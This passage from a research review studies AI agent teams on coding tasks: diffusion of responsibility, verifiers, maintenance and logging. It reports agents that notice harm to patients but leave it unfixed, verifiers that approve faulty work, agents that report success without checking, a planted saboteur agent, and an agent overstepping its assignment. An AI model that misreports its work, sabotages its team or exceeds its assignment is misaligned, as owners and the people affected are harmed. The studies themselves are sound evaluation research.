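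High sensitivity doesn't prove careful work either, because a program that treats everyone has a sensitivity of 100 percent. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard because, they reasoned, it shows how a fully informed, well-trained agent would settle the conflict. An owner who cared mainly about the budget might prefer the team's program, but would presumably still want to know how many patients it missed.

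### Testing, noticing harm and fixing it

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run to find out what the teams had left undone. Sonnet recorded whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real patient records, whether any had seen the program harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Reading a teammate's results didn't count as testing, and reducing an excessive cost didn't count as fixing. Sonnet had to support each "yes" with a quotation from the transcript.

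With Mythos Preview, plain teams tested less often than single agents, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These gaps appeared even though a team got credit for each step if any one of its nine agents did it. Agents that noticed harm but didn't fix it sometimes said it was a colleague's job or argued that it needed no fixing. Others said nothing and finished their module.

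Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could account for, using a method called mediation analysis. They fitted a formula to 1,054 runs:

sensitivity = model + arrangement + 0.096T − 0.176D + 0.358F

T is 1 if any agent tested the whole program and 0 otherwise. Likewise, D is 1 if any agent discovered harm, and F is 1 if any agent tried to fix it. The first two terms account for differences between models and between arrangements, such as a single agent or a plain team.

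Without T, D and F in the formula, the single agent's advantage over a plain team is 0.241, or about 24 percentage points. Adding T means comparing single agents that tested with teams that tested, and single agents that didn't with teams that didn't. The advantage then falls to 0.184. It falls to 0.168 with D and to 0.039 with F, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Single agents and teams that behaved alike in these three respects produced programs of similar sensitivity.

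The numbers in the formula may also show why testing alone isn't enough. Compared with a run in which nobody tested, sensitivity was about 28 points higher if an agent tested, found harm and tried to fix it (0.096 − 0.176 + 0.358 = 0.278). If an agent tested and found harm but nobody tried to fix it, sensitivity was 8 points lower. That is because agents are more likely to find harm in a bad program, not because finding harm made the program worse.

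The analysis can't prove that missing tests caused the gap. The researchers assigned runs to arrangements at random, so working in a team did lower sensitivity. But they only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program. A cautious agent might both test more and set a lower threshold for treatment, and the formula would then count some of the effect of caution as an effect of testing.

Sonnet also had each run's final sensitivity when it read the transcripts. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome, but it may still have recognized attempts at a fix more readily in runs that ended well. Coding the transcripts again with the outcomes hidden would reveal such a bias. Researchers could test the causal claim by running the assembled program automatically in a random half of the team runs and showing the agents how many patients it had missed.

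The news task offers less support, because including the three behaviours reduced the single agents' advantage only from 0.124 to 0.104. Agents in plain teams noticed harm in 7 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent on the sepsis task, and Mythos Preview teams never did. Something else must account for most of the single agents' advantage, possibly the initial design. Shen and colleagues found that single agents usually added fixed rules against misinformation to their recommenders, such as filtering out sensational headlines, while teams almost never did. If the manager doesn't assign such rules to anyone when it divides up the task, the team may have a less safe design before it tests anything.

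### Bystanders and narrow assignments

Srinivasan and colleagues interpret the missing checks as diffusion of responsibility. The idea goes back to the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who argued in the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* calls this a dominant theory in the field. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* suggests it could also explain why people ignore requests emailed to many recipients.

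Later research found limits to the theory. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a meta-analysis found that the bystander effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can make help more likely. In security-camera footage from three countries, a bystander intervened in about nine out of ten public conflicts.

It is uncertain how far the comparison with people extends to language models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic psychological effects appear in agents only when the prompt names the experiment, and its planned bystander test is still to come. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that output per agent falls as a team grows, as it does in human groups, but calls this a structural analogy rather than evidence that agents loaf as people do. The agents' answers in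 that study were much more alike than people's, so additional agents contributed little new.

Each coder in the sepsis teams also had instructions for only one module, while the single agent had the whole task. A coder that didn't test the whole program may have been following those instructions rather than relying on its teammates to do so. Free riding is an unlikely explanation, because the agents shared a goal.

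An experiment could separate the effect of teammates from the effect of a narrow assignment by giving a lone agent the instructions for one module, with the other seven already in place. If the agent also failed to test the whole program, the assignment would be enough to explain the neglect. If it ran the test, the presence of teammates would matter too.

### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues first tried peer review. Depending on the version, a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager had to approve each module. A stricter form, called safety review, required reviewers to consider how the module would affect the whole system. Neither form reliably closed the gap on either task.

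Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and should fix any safety problem it saw no matter whose module it came from, didn't work reliably either. Neither did requiring coders to report problems to the manager, who would then decide what to do.

Three other measures had more effect on the sepsis task. One was a group chat for all nine agents. Another was a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work and shared with every coder. The third was a safety lead, a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole product's safety and allowed to change any file. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to a plain team's average sensitivity.

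| Model | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 | 4.7 |

Mythos Preview's plain teams must have done very badly. Sensitivity can't exceed 100 percent, so if the document and the lead together added 84 points, the plain teams averaged 16 percent or less, meaning they treated at most four or five of the 28 patients with sepsis.

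The safety lead and the safety document seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested more, noticed more harm and fixed more of it. These behaviours accounted for 76 percent of the lead's benefit but only 6 percent of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document led coders to make more cautious choices within their own modules, which would explain why combining the two was the most reliable remedy.

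The lead was much less useful on the news task. A lead alone raised the safety score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The document alone raised it by 5.3 points and the two together by 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. In the consulting tasks, an "ethics lead" with authority over the team raised Opus 4.1's ethics score above that of a single agent. The case for a lead is therefore strong for the sepsis program and the consulting proposals, but an owner can't assume that a lead will make every product safe.

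### Why a named agent with authority does better

Reviewers who approve modules one at a time can miss a fault that appears only when the modules run together, such as the online shop's five-cent discount. A general duty to test the whole product leaves open who will do it. Agents that share a goal can still fail to run a test if nobody gives them different roles, as the theory of teams predicts. In the version where everyone was responsible, every coder had permission to fix any module, but none had the specific job of checking the assembled program. In the version where coders reported to the manager, the manager was the single, named decision-maker, but it couldn't edit files and depended on coders to notice problems. The safety lead had both the specific job of checking the assembled program and the means to do it.

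The lead on the sepsis task was a copy of the same model as its teammates, so its success also suggests that lack of ability wasn't the main problem there. The result best fits the scope explanation, since checking the whole product became part of one agent's assignment. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from being named lead and how much from authority. Researchers could separate the two by appointing a lead who may test everything but must ask the other coders to make any changes.

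### Whether a separate verifier is a real check

Many agent teams already include a member whose only job is to approve the finished work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such verifiers do this. A planner read the full requirements, an executor wrote the code from a shorter brief, and a verifier decided whether the result met the requirements. Each role worked in its own isolated container, with access only to certain files and tools. An automatic grader then checked the code.

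The main test of verifiers used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, in every combination of roles. Verifiers approved 49.4 percent of the work that the grader rejected. GPT-5.4 Mini was the strictest, approving 36 percent of such work, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient, approving 77 percent. Verifiers rejected only 6.6 percent of the work that the grader passed.

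Suppose 20 of 100 submissions are correct, slightly more than in these runs. At those rates, a verifier would approve about 19 of the correct ones and 40 of the 80 faulty ones. Only about a third of the approved submissions would be correct, so the owner would still have to check them.

Kim and colleagues also report two lower approval rates for faulty work. Of the 2,025 runs, 942 had no valid verdict, and if a missing verdict counts as a refusal to approve, verifiers approved 22.3 percent of the faulty work. On a subset of tasks whose graders the researchers had audited, the rate was 38.7 percent.

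Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. Larger models can also accept other agents' false claims. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* describes tests in which a prompt presented a wrong answer as the view of other agents. With two such agents, GPT-5.4's accuracy on tasks from a coding benchmark fell from 100 to 23 percent, although its private reasoning was often sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. The study tested whether models resist a false consensus, so it doesn't show whether they would run a test that nobody had assigned. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so it remains unknown whether other models would do so.

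The verifiers' mistakes may be partly due to the design of *TeamBench*, which didn't let them run the code, so they had to rely on the executor's test logs. People in the same position did no better. In all 11 sessions with three-person teams, the team declared its work a pass, although on average the work met only 60 percent of the grader's checks.

Evidence is mixed on whether teams do better with a verifier. When Gemini 3 Flash filled every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Across 13 models on 90 tasks, most of which were also part of that test, an average of 19 percent of runs passed with a verifier and 16 percent without one. But that whole advantage came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. As single agents, both also passed more often when they couldn't see the full requirements than when they could, which makes their results hard to interpret.

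Giving the verifier more power didn't solve the problem either. When Kim and colleagues assigned roles only through instructions and let all agents use the same tools, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 3.6 times as often, but about as many runs passed as before (43 percent compared with 41). Permission to change files may therefore not be enough for a safety lead, which also has to run the assembled product and see how it fails.

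A program can enforce some rules better than any agent. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave teams a *TeamBench* task with a shared limit of 20 commands. The teams exceeded it in all five runs, and in four of five when they could see the running total. When the software refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit. A similar program could reject a sepsis classifier that flags too few of the patients known to have the disease. Someone would still have to choose the minimum, since the two goals are incompatible.

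### Correcting a teammate

A checker that finds a fault may fail to get it corrected. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied this in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, using a cooking game in which four copies of GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to prepare and serve as many soups as possible. In most conditions, one player had hidden instructions to disrupt the team. Depending on the condition, it broke its promises, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients in inconvenient places. It kept doing this whatever the others told it, so the team could recover only by reorganizing around it.

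The other players named the culprit in at least 88 percent of games in each condition. They less often named the culprit and described the problem in the same message, as in "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes". That happened in 61 percent of games with a promise-breaker, 54 percent with a player who took over others' jobs and 31 percent with one who misplaced ingredients. Teams recovered best from the promise-breaker and hardly at all from the misplaced ingredients. In most games with misplaced ingredients, players kept repeating the same request, such as asking for a tomato slice, without working out why none had arrived.

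Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on blame and diagnosis appearing together. They infer this from a pattern across three kinds of disruption, but the pattern could also arise because misplaced ingredients do damage that is harder to repair. The online shop's switch to cents is comparable, because the refund agent's change caused a problem that appears in the discount module. The discount agent would learn little from "The refund agent broke discounts" but would know what to do after reading "Prices are now in cents, so a discount of 5 must become 500."

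Instructing players to identify whoever was causing a problem and tell them what to do raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 in teams with a player who misplaced ingredients. But it reduced output from 8.0 soups to 5.0 in teams with no disruptive player, because players treated ordinary delays as failures and interrupted one another to complain. At these rates, the instructions would increase average output only if at least 59 percent of teams had a player who misplaced ingredients. This is another reason to give one agent the job of checking rather than ask everyone to watch everyone else.

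### When keeping to one's assignment is safer

Srinivasan and colleagues note that training teaches agents to follow specifications closely, so agents that keep to their own modules are often behaving as their developers intended. Going beyond an assignment can do harm, as in the PocketOS deletion and the cooking game. Players who took over their teammates' jobs in the game were doing useful work, but their teams served 5.0 soups under the ordinary instructions, compared with 8.0 for teams without such a player. In a shared codebase, an agent that "fixes" a module it doesn't understand may undo something another agent needs.

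A safety lead limits this risk because only one agent has permission to change everything. The other coders can keep to their modules and report what they notice, as long as the lead has to act on their reports. In the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, agents emailed ethical concerns to colleagues who were busy with their own tasks. Those colleagues ignored the concerns and left the agents who had raised them out of later emails.

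## Reviews of finished agent work: what passing tests leave out

The experiments described so far followed agents while they worked. Another method starts with finished work that has passed an automatic test, and either a maintainer judges whether the project would merge it or another agent tries to build on it. In the online shop example, a maintainer might ask where the switch to cents is documented, and the next agent to work on prices might get them wrong before learning of the switch.

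Most of these studies examine one agent at a time, so their results are relevant to measurement and ability, and a little to scope, but not to free riding. The studies also leave out logging, which is easier to study in real pull requests.

### What maintainers would merge

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38 percent of its attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

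| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect function | 11 | 1 |
| Inadequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems | 7 | 2 |

(Two of the tasks needed no documentation.)

One passing attempt added a function to stdlib that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. The function worked, but it contained redundant checks and repeated work that an existing function could have done. Its tests, documentation and formatting also fell short. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average estimate was 26 minutes for the four passing attempts and 42 for all 15, while the developers had taken an average of 78 minutes to do such a task from scratch. The repair times are rough guesses by people who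 didn't maintain the projects, but they suggest that about a third of the work could remain after the tests pass.

Three of the four passing attempts had formatting or type errors even though METR had told the agent to run the projects' formatting checks, so scope can't explain those errors. Scope might explain the poor documentation, because the prompt included a request for testing instructions but didn't mention the project's own documentation. METR also suspected that training on automatically scored tasks makes models better at what a program can check, as the multitask model would predict, but a review of one model can't show this.

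This first review also lacked a human baseline. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of three popular Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores an agent's fix with the tests that came with the developers' own fix. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

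The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent after adjustment. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores.

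The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the result was much the same under a more lenient standard, which counted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of the human patches met this standard, yet the models' scores were still roughly half their automatic scores.

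Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for such cases among 27 issues and found one.

### Faulty function and missing upkeep

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the last group could include missing upkeep, and it mixes upkeep with matters of style. The tests missed the faults in the first two groups. Those faults may mean that an agent checked its work too little, but the finished patch doesn't show what the agent checked.

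Newer models in the study did better. Claude Opus 4 had only a slightly larger share of its patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining quality problems.

METR removed leftover debugging files before the review because nobody had told the agents to delete them, and for a similar reason it asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Both decisions were fair to the agents, but they mean that the study didn't test cleanup and tested verification only indirectly. Some agents evidently left files behind, but it is unknown how many did so or whether one line in the prompt would have prevented it. The finding that about half of the passing patches weren't mergeable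 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents neglect upkeep.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark that includes some upkeep in the assignment. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers designed for their own projects. The agent receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. Besides checking whether the program works, the grader can require the agent to delete certain files. It can also run the agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, so it would catch a token test that passes whatever the code does.

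A patch scores zero if it misses any requirement that the maintainer considers essential. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when Cognition published the benchmark in June 2026, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87 percent on the 50 easiest, so the lowest score reflects the choice of tasks as much as the model. Because a wrong result and a missing test can both lead to a zero, the scores don't measure upkeep separately, but they do show that including upkeep in the assignment isn't always enough to produce a mergeable patch. Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The June scores are a poor guide to later models.

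In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 printed the first line through this function and the rest directly. Both currently print to the same place, so the output is correct. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. Tests of the current output can't detect this problem, and whoever changes the function will have to deal with it.

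### When an agent inherits its own work

Maintainers who reject a patch are partly predicting that it would make later work on the code harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect directly. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Every task began in a fresh session, so agents working from their own changes had no memory of making them.

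The researchers then calculated

Δ = (share solved from the agent's own code) − (share solved from the developers' code)

Both sides of each pair had the same task, agent and tests, so apart from chance, Δ reflects only the inherited code. Five coding systems, each run with both GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs.

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code, and every combination of system and model did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain the loss, because on the first task, where both conditions started from identical code, the own-code condition scored 1.8 points higher. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When success also required passing all the earlier tests, the success rate was 14.0 points lower, at 19.6 percent instead of 33.6.

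Almost all of the loss occurred in the roughly two thirds of pairs where the agent's own code already failed tests from earlier tasks. The table shows Δ in percentage points.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |

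The first row accounts for about 92 percent of the overall loss on new tasks. The differences in the second row are small enough to be due to chance. Pan and colleagues also removed a few cases where the agent's earlier work had already solved the new task, or where they couldn't check this, and still found no disadvantage.

The −21.9 figure is partly due to how it is defined, because code that fails an earlier test keeps failing it until somebody repairs it. Such repairs were rare, and only 1.9 percent of the tasks in that row ended with all tests passing. These results don't show that the agents ignored known faults, because they couldn't see the earlier tests and nobody had asked them to look for old problems. The pyflow agents that named an outdated instruction in their reports but left it uncorrected are better evidence of neglect.

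An "inherited failure" often comes from work that was never right, though the term may suggest that an agent broke something that used to work. At the start of the second task, the code fails earlier tests exactly when the agent failed the first task, and agents solved only about 43 percent of first tasks. In 28 percent of inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task.

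Agents that take over from other models may face a similar situation. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives agents unfinished work left by agents running DeepSeek, Qwen or GLM models. Of the 165 starting points in its larger set, 89 percent still passed every test that had passed before the first agent began, and 53 percent were only one to three tests short of completion. The benchmark includes only failed attempts, so it can't show how often agents break working code in general.

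A faulty first attempt can mislead the next agent. In one SWE-Maintain task sequence, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of changes to code. The first task was to let the library read such a list from a piece of text. The agent split the text into lines but lost the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task asked for the same ability in another part of the library. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own code, it copied the faulty method and failed again.

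A loss of 7.6 points means about one extra failure in every 13 tasks. If the shop's repository had a fault that did as much harm and nobody fixed it, about four more of the next 50 tasks would fail.

It is harder to say how much an owner would gain by repairing such faults. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that Pan and colleagues selected the sequences in which earlier tests passed, rather than repairing repositories at random. The selected tasks were also easier. When agents started from the developers' code, they passed all tests in 54.3 percent of the selected tasks and 23.7 percent of the others. Comparing results on the same task from different starting code removes that difference in difficulty, but bad starting code might still do more harm on harder tasks. Researchers could settle this by repairing a random half of the failing repositories and giving agents the same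 next task in both halves.

### Broken behaviour or untidy code

Code that passes its tests can still cause problems later. In another SWE-Maintain sequence, an agent had to make parse_crontab, a scheduling library, work with Python 3, which had dropped some names the library used. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines the task required. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. But code added later relied on the developers' definitions, so eight of ten tests failed on the third task when the agent started from its own version.

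Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that such trouble goes beyond isolated cases. Their method, CodeThread, removes the contents of selected functions from a real project and has an agent write new ones. The researchers kept only versions that passed the existing tests without also solving the project's next real issue. An agent then worked on that issue twice, once with the human-written functions and once with the agent-written ones.

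The agents did worse with agent-written functions than with human-written ones in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark that requires longer changes across several files. Over the 406 tasks that all four models had in common, the average drop was about 5.5 points. In 454 cases in the full set, the agents succeeded with only one of the two versions. They succeeded with the human version in about 292 of these and with the agent's in about 162.

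This seems to contradict SWE-Maintain, where agents lost little or nothing by starting from their own code if it passed the earlier tests. SWE-Maintain's margin of error runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1, so chance alone probably can't explain the difference. The design of the tasks may explain it. In CodeThread, the second task involves functions the agent has just rewritten, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain didn't depend on the earlier ones. CodeThread also used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

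The two studies agree more closely on the size and complexity of the code, which didn't explain the damage in either study. Patel and colleagues looked at the cases in which only one version led to success, and none of several standard measures of the first agent's code, covering complexity and length, predicted which version that would be. The odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, for instance by returning an empty result where the human version reported an error. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and couldn't link any of them to later failures.

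An unexpected change in error handling is a change in behaviour, even if no existing test covers it. Together, the studies therefore give stronger evidence that incorrect or altered behaviour hinders later agents than that untidy code does, but they don't show that untidy code is harmless. Pan and colleagues had only 36 failures for that part of their analysis, and the estimates for complexity in CodeThread are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Patel and colleagues also used a language model to trace failures to their causes. It attributed about a fifth of them to changed input checks or error handling and left most of the rest unexplained.

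Both studies had only agents continue the work. In SWE-Maintain, when agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3 percent more tokens on their own code. People may find untidy code a bigger obstacle than agents do, so a maintainer who turns down a verbose patch may be saving human readers time.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), published in November, tests agents on sequences longer than three tasks, with 5 to 15 dependent steps on one codebase. Agents often pass individual steps but rarely complete the whole sequence. That alone doesn't prove that bad code accumulates, because an agent with a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten steps would complete all ten only 35 percent of the time. The more informative result is that agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. The refund agent in the shop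 could do the same, since it would write its tests in cents and they would all pass.

Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests from earlier tasks before declaring a new task finished. Their experiment kept those tests hidden, so it didn't try this remedy, but running them would catch some faults while the responsible agent is still at work. Suppose the discount agent had left a test that takes a real price from the shop and checks that a five-dollar code reduces it by five dollars. That test would fail as soon as the refund agent switched to cents, while the change was still in that agent's context.

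## Records from real projects: which upkeep agents do, skip and leave to people

In a benchmark, researchers choose the task and decide what counts as success. Pull requests from real projects record what developers gave agents to do and what happened to the results. They also include logging, which the reviews of finished patches left out.

### Logging in 81 repositories

In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in the same 81 open-source repositories. They looked for changes to log statements, the lines of code that make a program record events while it runs, such as a failed payment. These logs record what the program does, not what the agent did, but both kinds of record help people who later investigate a fault.

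Overall, agents changed logging in 20.7 percent of their pull requests, and people did so in 23.4 percent of theirs. Nobody changed any logging in four of the repositories. In 45 of the other 77 (58.4 percent), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did, and in 29 they changed it in a larger share.

The gap between repositories is statistically significant, but it may not be due to neglect. The search covered only program files and skipped Python and Java tests, so a pull request that changed only documentation could never count as changing logging. Agents and people could change logging equally often, in one in four of the pull requests that change the program itself, and the whole gap would still appear if 17 percent of agents' pull requests and 6 percent of people's changed only documentation or tests. Ouatiti and colleagues didn't separate the pull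 requests by purpose.

When agents did change logging, they changed about 30 percent more log statements per 1,000 lines of code than people did, in the 67 repositories where both had changed logging. Most of this difference is due to the size of the changes. The agents' changes were smaller (a median of 1,279 lines compared with 2,771), and small changes have denser logging whoever writes them. Among changes of more than 2,500 lines, the two densities were almost equal.

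Agents also wrote log messages about as long as people's and mostly logged errors in the same places. Agents and people differed more in how they logged routine events. In about a third of the repositories, people put more log statements inside loops than agents did, and in a quarter, people used the log level for ordinary progress messages more often. An error message can help an agent debug its own code, while a record of a successful payment mostly helps the people running the shop.

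These findings all describe older agents. The paper is dated April 2026 but lists July 2026 as the end of the period its data covers. July 2025 is more likely, since the models named in the paper include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

### Requests for logging and later repairs

Developers rarely asked for logging. Ouatiti and colleagues found public instructions for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests, in the issue that described the task or in an instruction file in the repository. Only 61 of these pull requests (4.7 percent) had an instruction about logging. Developers may have given other logging instructions in private chats.

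| Where the instruction was | What it asked for | Pull requests | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Add logging | 5 | 2 |
| Issue | Change existing logging | 8 | 3 |
| Issue | Remove logging | 2 | 0 |
| Repository file | Add logging | 36 | 3 |
| Repository file | Remove debugging output | 10 | 10 |

The paper's headline figure is that agents didn't follow 67 percent of logging requests. This appears to come from the 15 requests in issues, of which agents followed five. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 85 percent. Specific wording didn't visibly help, since agents followed 3 of 11 specific requests and 2 of 4 vague ones.

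The results for repository files are harder to interpret. All ten successes in the last row come from one project, and the agents there may never have added any debugging output to remove. Some agents may not have loaded the file that told them to add logging. A standing rule such as "log all errors" requires nothing of an agent that is correcting a spelling mistake, so some of the 33 failures may not be failures. The requests in issues are better evidence because logging was part of the assignment, so the ten that agents didn't follow did apply to the task.

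Ouatiti and colleagues also tracked changes to log statements after an agent had opened its pull request. People made 72.5 percent of these changes, usually without any comment in the review, and the researchers call these people "silent janitors". That is a smaller share than in human pull requests, where people made 99.5 percent of the later changes. Among pull requests that changed logging, someone later revised it in 77 percent of agents' and 82 percent of people's.

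A later change isn't necessarily a repair, since developers often add log statements temporarily. The researchers also identified people by the account that made each change, so an agent working through its developer's account would count as a person. The safest reading is that agents' logging needs about as much later attention as people's.

### What agents' pull requests are for

Documentation was the most common topic of the pull requests studied in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which covered 9,428 pull requests by five coding agents in 489 Python repositories. This suggests that agents do not neglect upkeep in general. Dependencies (the outside software a program relies on) and testing were the next most common topics. A language model summarized each pull request, and a program grouped the summaries by topic. The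 topic was right for 87 of 100 sampled pull requests.

The method gives each pull request one main topic, so a feature that came with a page of documentation would count only as a feature. OpenAI's Codex wrote 64 percent of the pull requests, and the researchers didn't compare the topics with those of people's work. One of the rarest topics was token management, which the researchers describe as including API keys and other credentials. Developers may prefer to handle these themselves, or few agents may have noticed a key that needed removing, but a count of pull requests can't show which.

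In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people by matching pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to the same developers' own work in the same projects. They then read 213 of the agents' merged pull requests and 221 of the people's, and gave each at least one label.

| Purpose | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
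| Restructuring code | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Build settings and dependencies | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Automatic checks and workflows | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Chores, such as version numbers and general cleanup | 3.8% | 10.4% |

Watanabe and colleagues add up the last three rows, which gives 20.7 percent for agents and 21.2 percent for people, and conclude that the two contribute almost equally to maintenance and configuration. But within that total, agents worked on build settings three times as often as people did, and people did chores nearly three times as often as agents did. The agents didn't necessarily avoid chores, because developers chose which work to hand over, and many would find it quicker to change a version number themselves.

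Agents might do upkeep when it is the assigned task and skip it when it is only part of another task. That would explain why they submit many documentation pull requests but neglect logging. It would also fit the RepoClean experiment, in which agents deleted much less obsolete code when the request didn't mention cleanup.

The main evidence against this idea is that about half of the agents' pull requests that changed tests also added a feature. Agents combined several purposes in 40 percent of their pull requests, and people did so in 12 percent. Agents also wrote much longer descriptions of their work, with a median of 355 words compared with 56. Those descriptions are a kind of log that nobody had to request separately. Their length may also have made it easier for the researchers to find several purposes in one pull request, which would exaggerate the difference between 40 and 12 percent.

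The logging requests that agents didn't follow are also evidence against the idea, because agents left out upkeep that was part of the assignment. More of the evidence fits a different rule, that agents do accompanying upkeep when it helps them finish their own task. A test helps an agent find its own bugs and a description helps get its pull request accepted, but a log statement for someone operating the software next year does neither.

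This rule is only a conjecture, since developers may have asked for the tests in instructions that the researchers didn't see. To test it directly, researchers could give agents the same features to build, and ask half of them for documentation in the original request and the rest in a separate assignment afterwards. They would have to measure the documentation's quality as well as its quantity, since 29 percent of the agents' pull requests that developers revised before merging needed changes to documentation.

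### Upkeep as the whole assignment

DoorDash uses some agents only for cleanup. An outdated feature flag, a switch that nobody needs any more, can do great damage if someone turns it on again. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* cites a trading firm that reused an old flag and set off $460 million of unintended trades within 45 minutes. In May 2026 DoorDash had 1,659 outdated flags. A program already opened a ticket for each one and assigned it to the person who had created the flag, but the backlog kept growing. Each removal took an estimated one to two hours, which suggests that the time required kept people from doing the work even when it was clearly assigned to them.

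The company's engineers examined the 50 most recent removals by their agents. They accepted 31 as submitted and 14 after a small revision, and had to finish the other five themselves. A removal took 13.8 minutes and $4.79 of computing on average. At that price, the whole backlog would cost about $8,000, plus the time engineers spend on approvals and reviews. The agents succeeded with all 6 of the simple flags, 17 of the 18 medium ones and 22 of the 26 complex ones. In the five failures, the agents had missed one or two links in a long chain of functions. The engineers saw no bugs from any of the removals.

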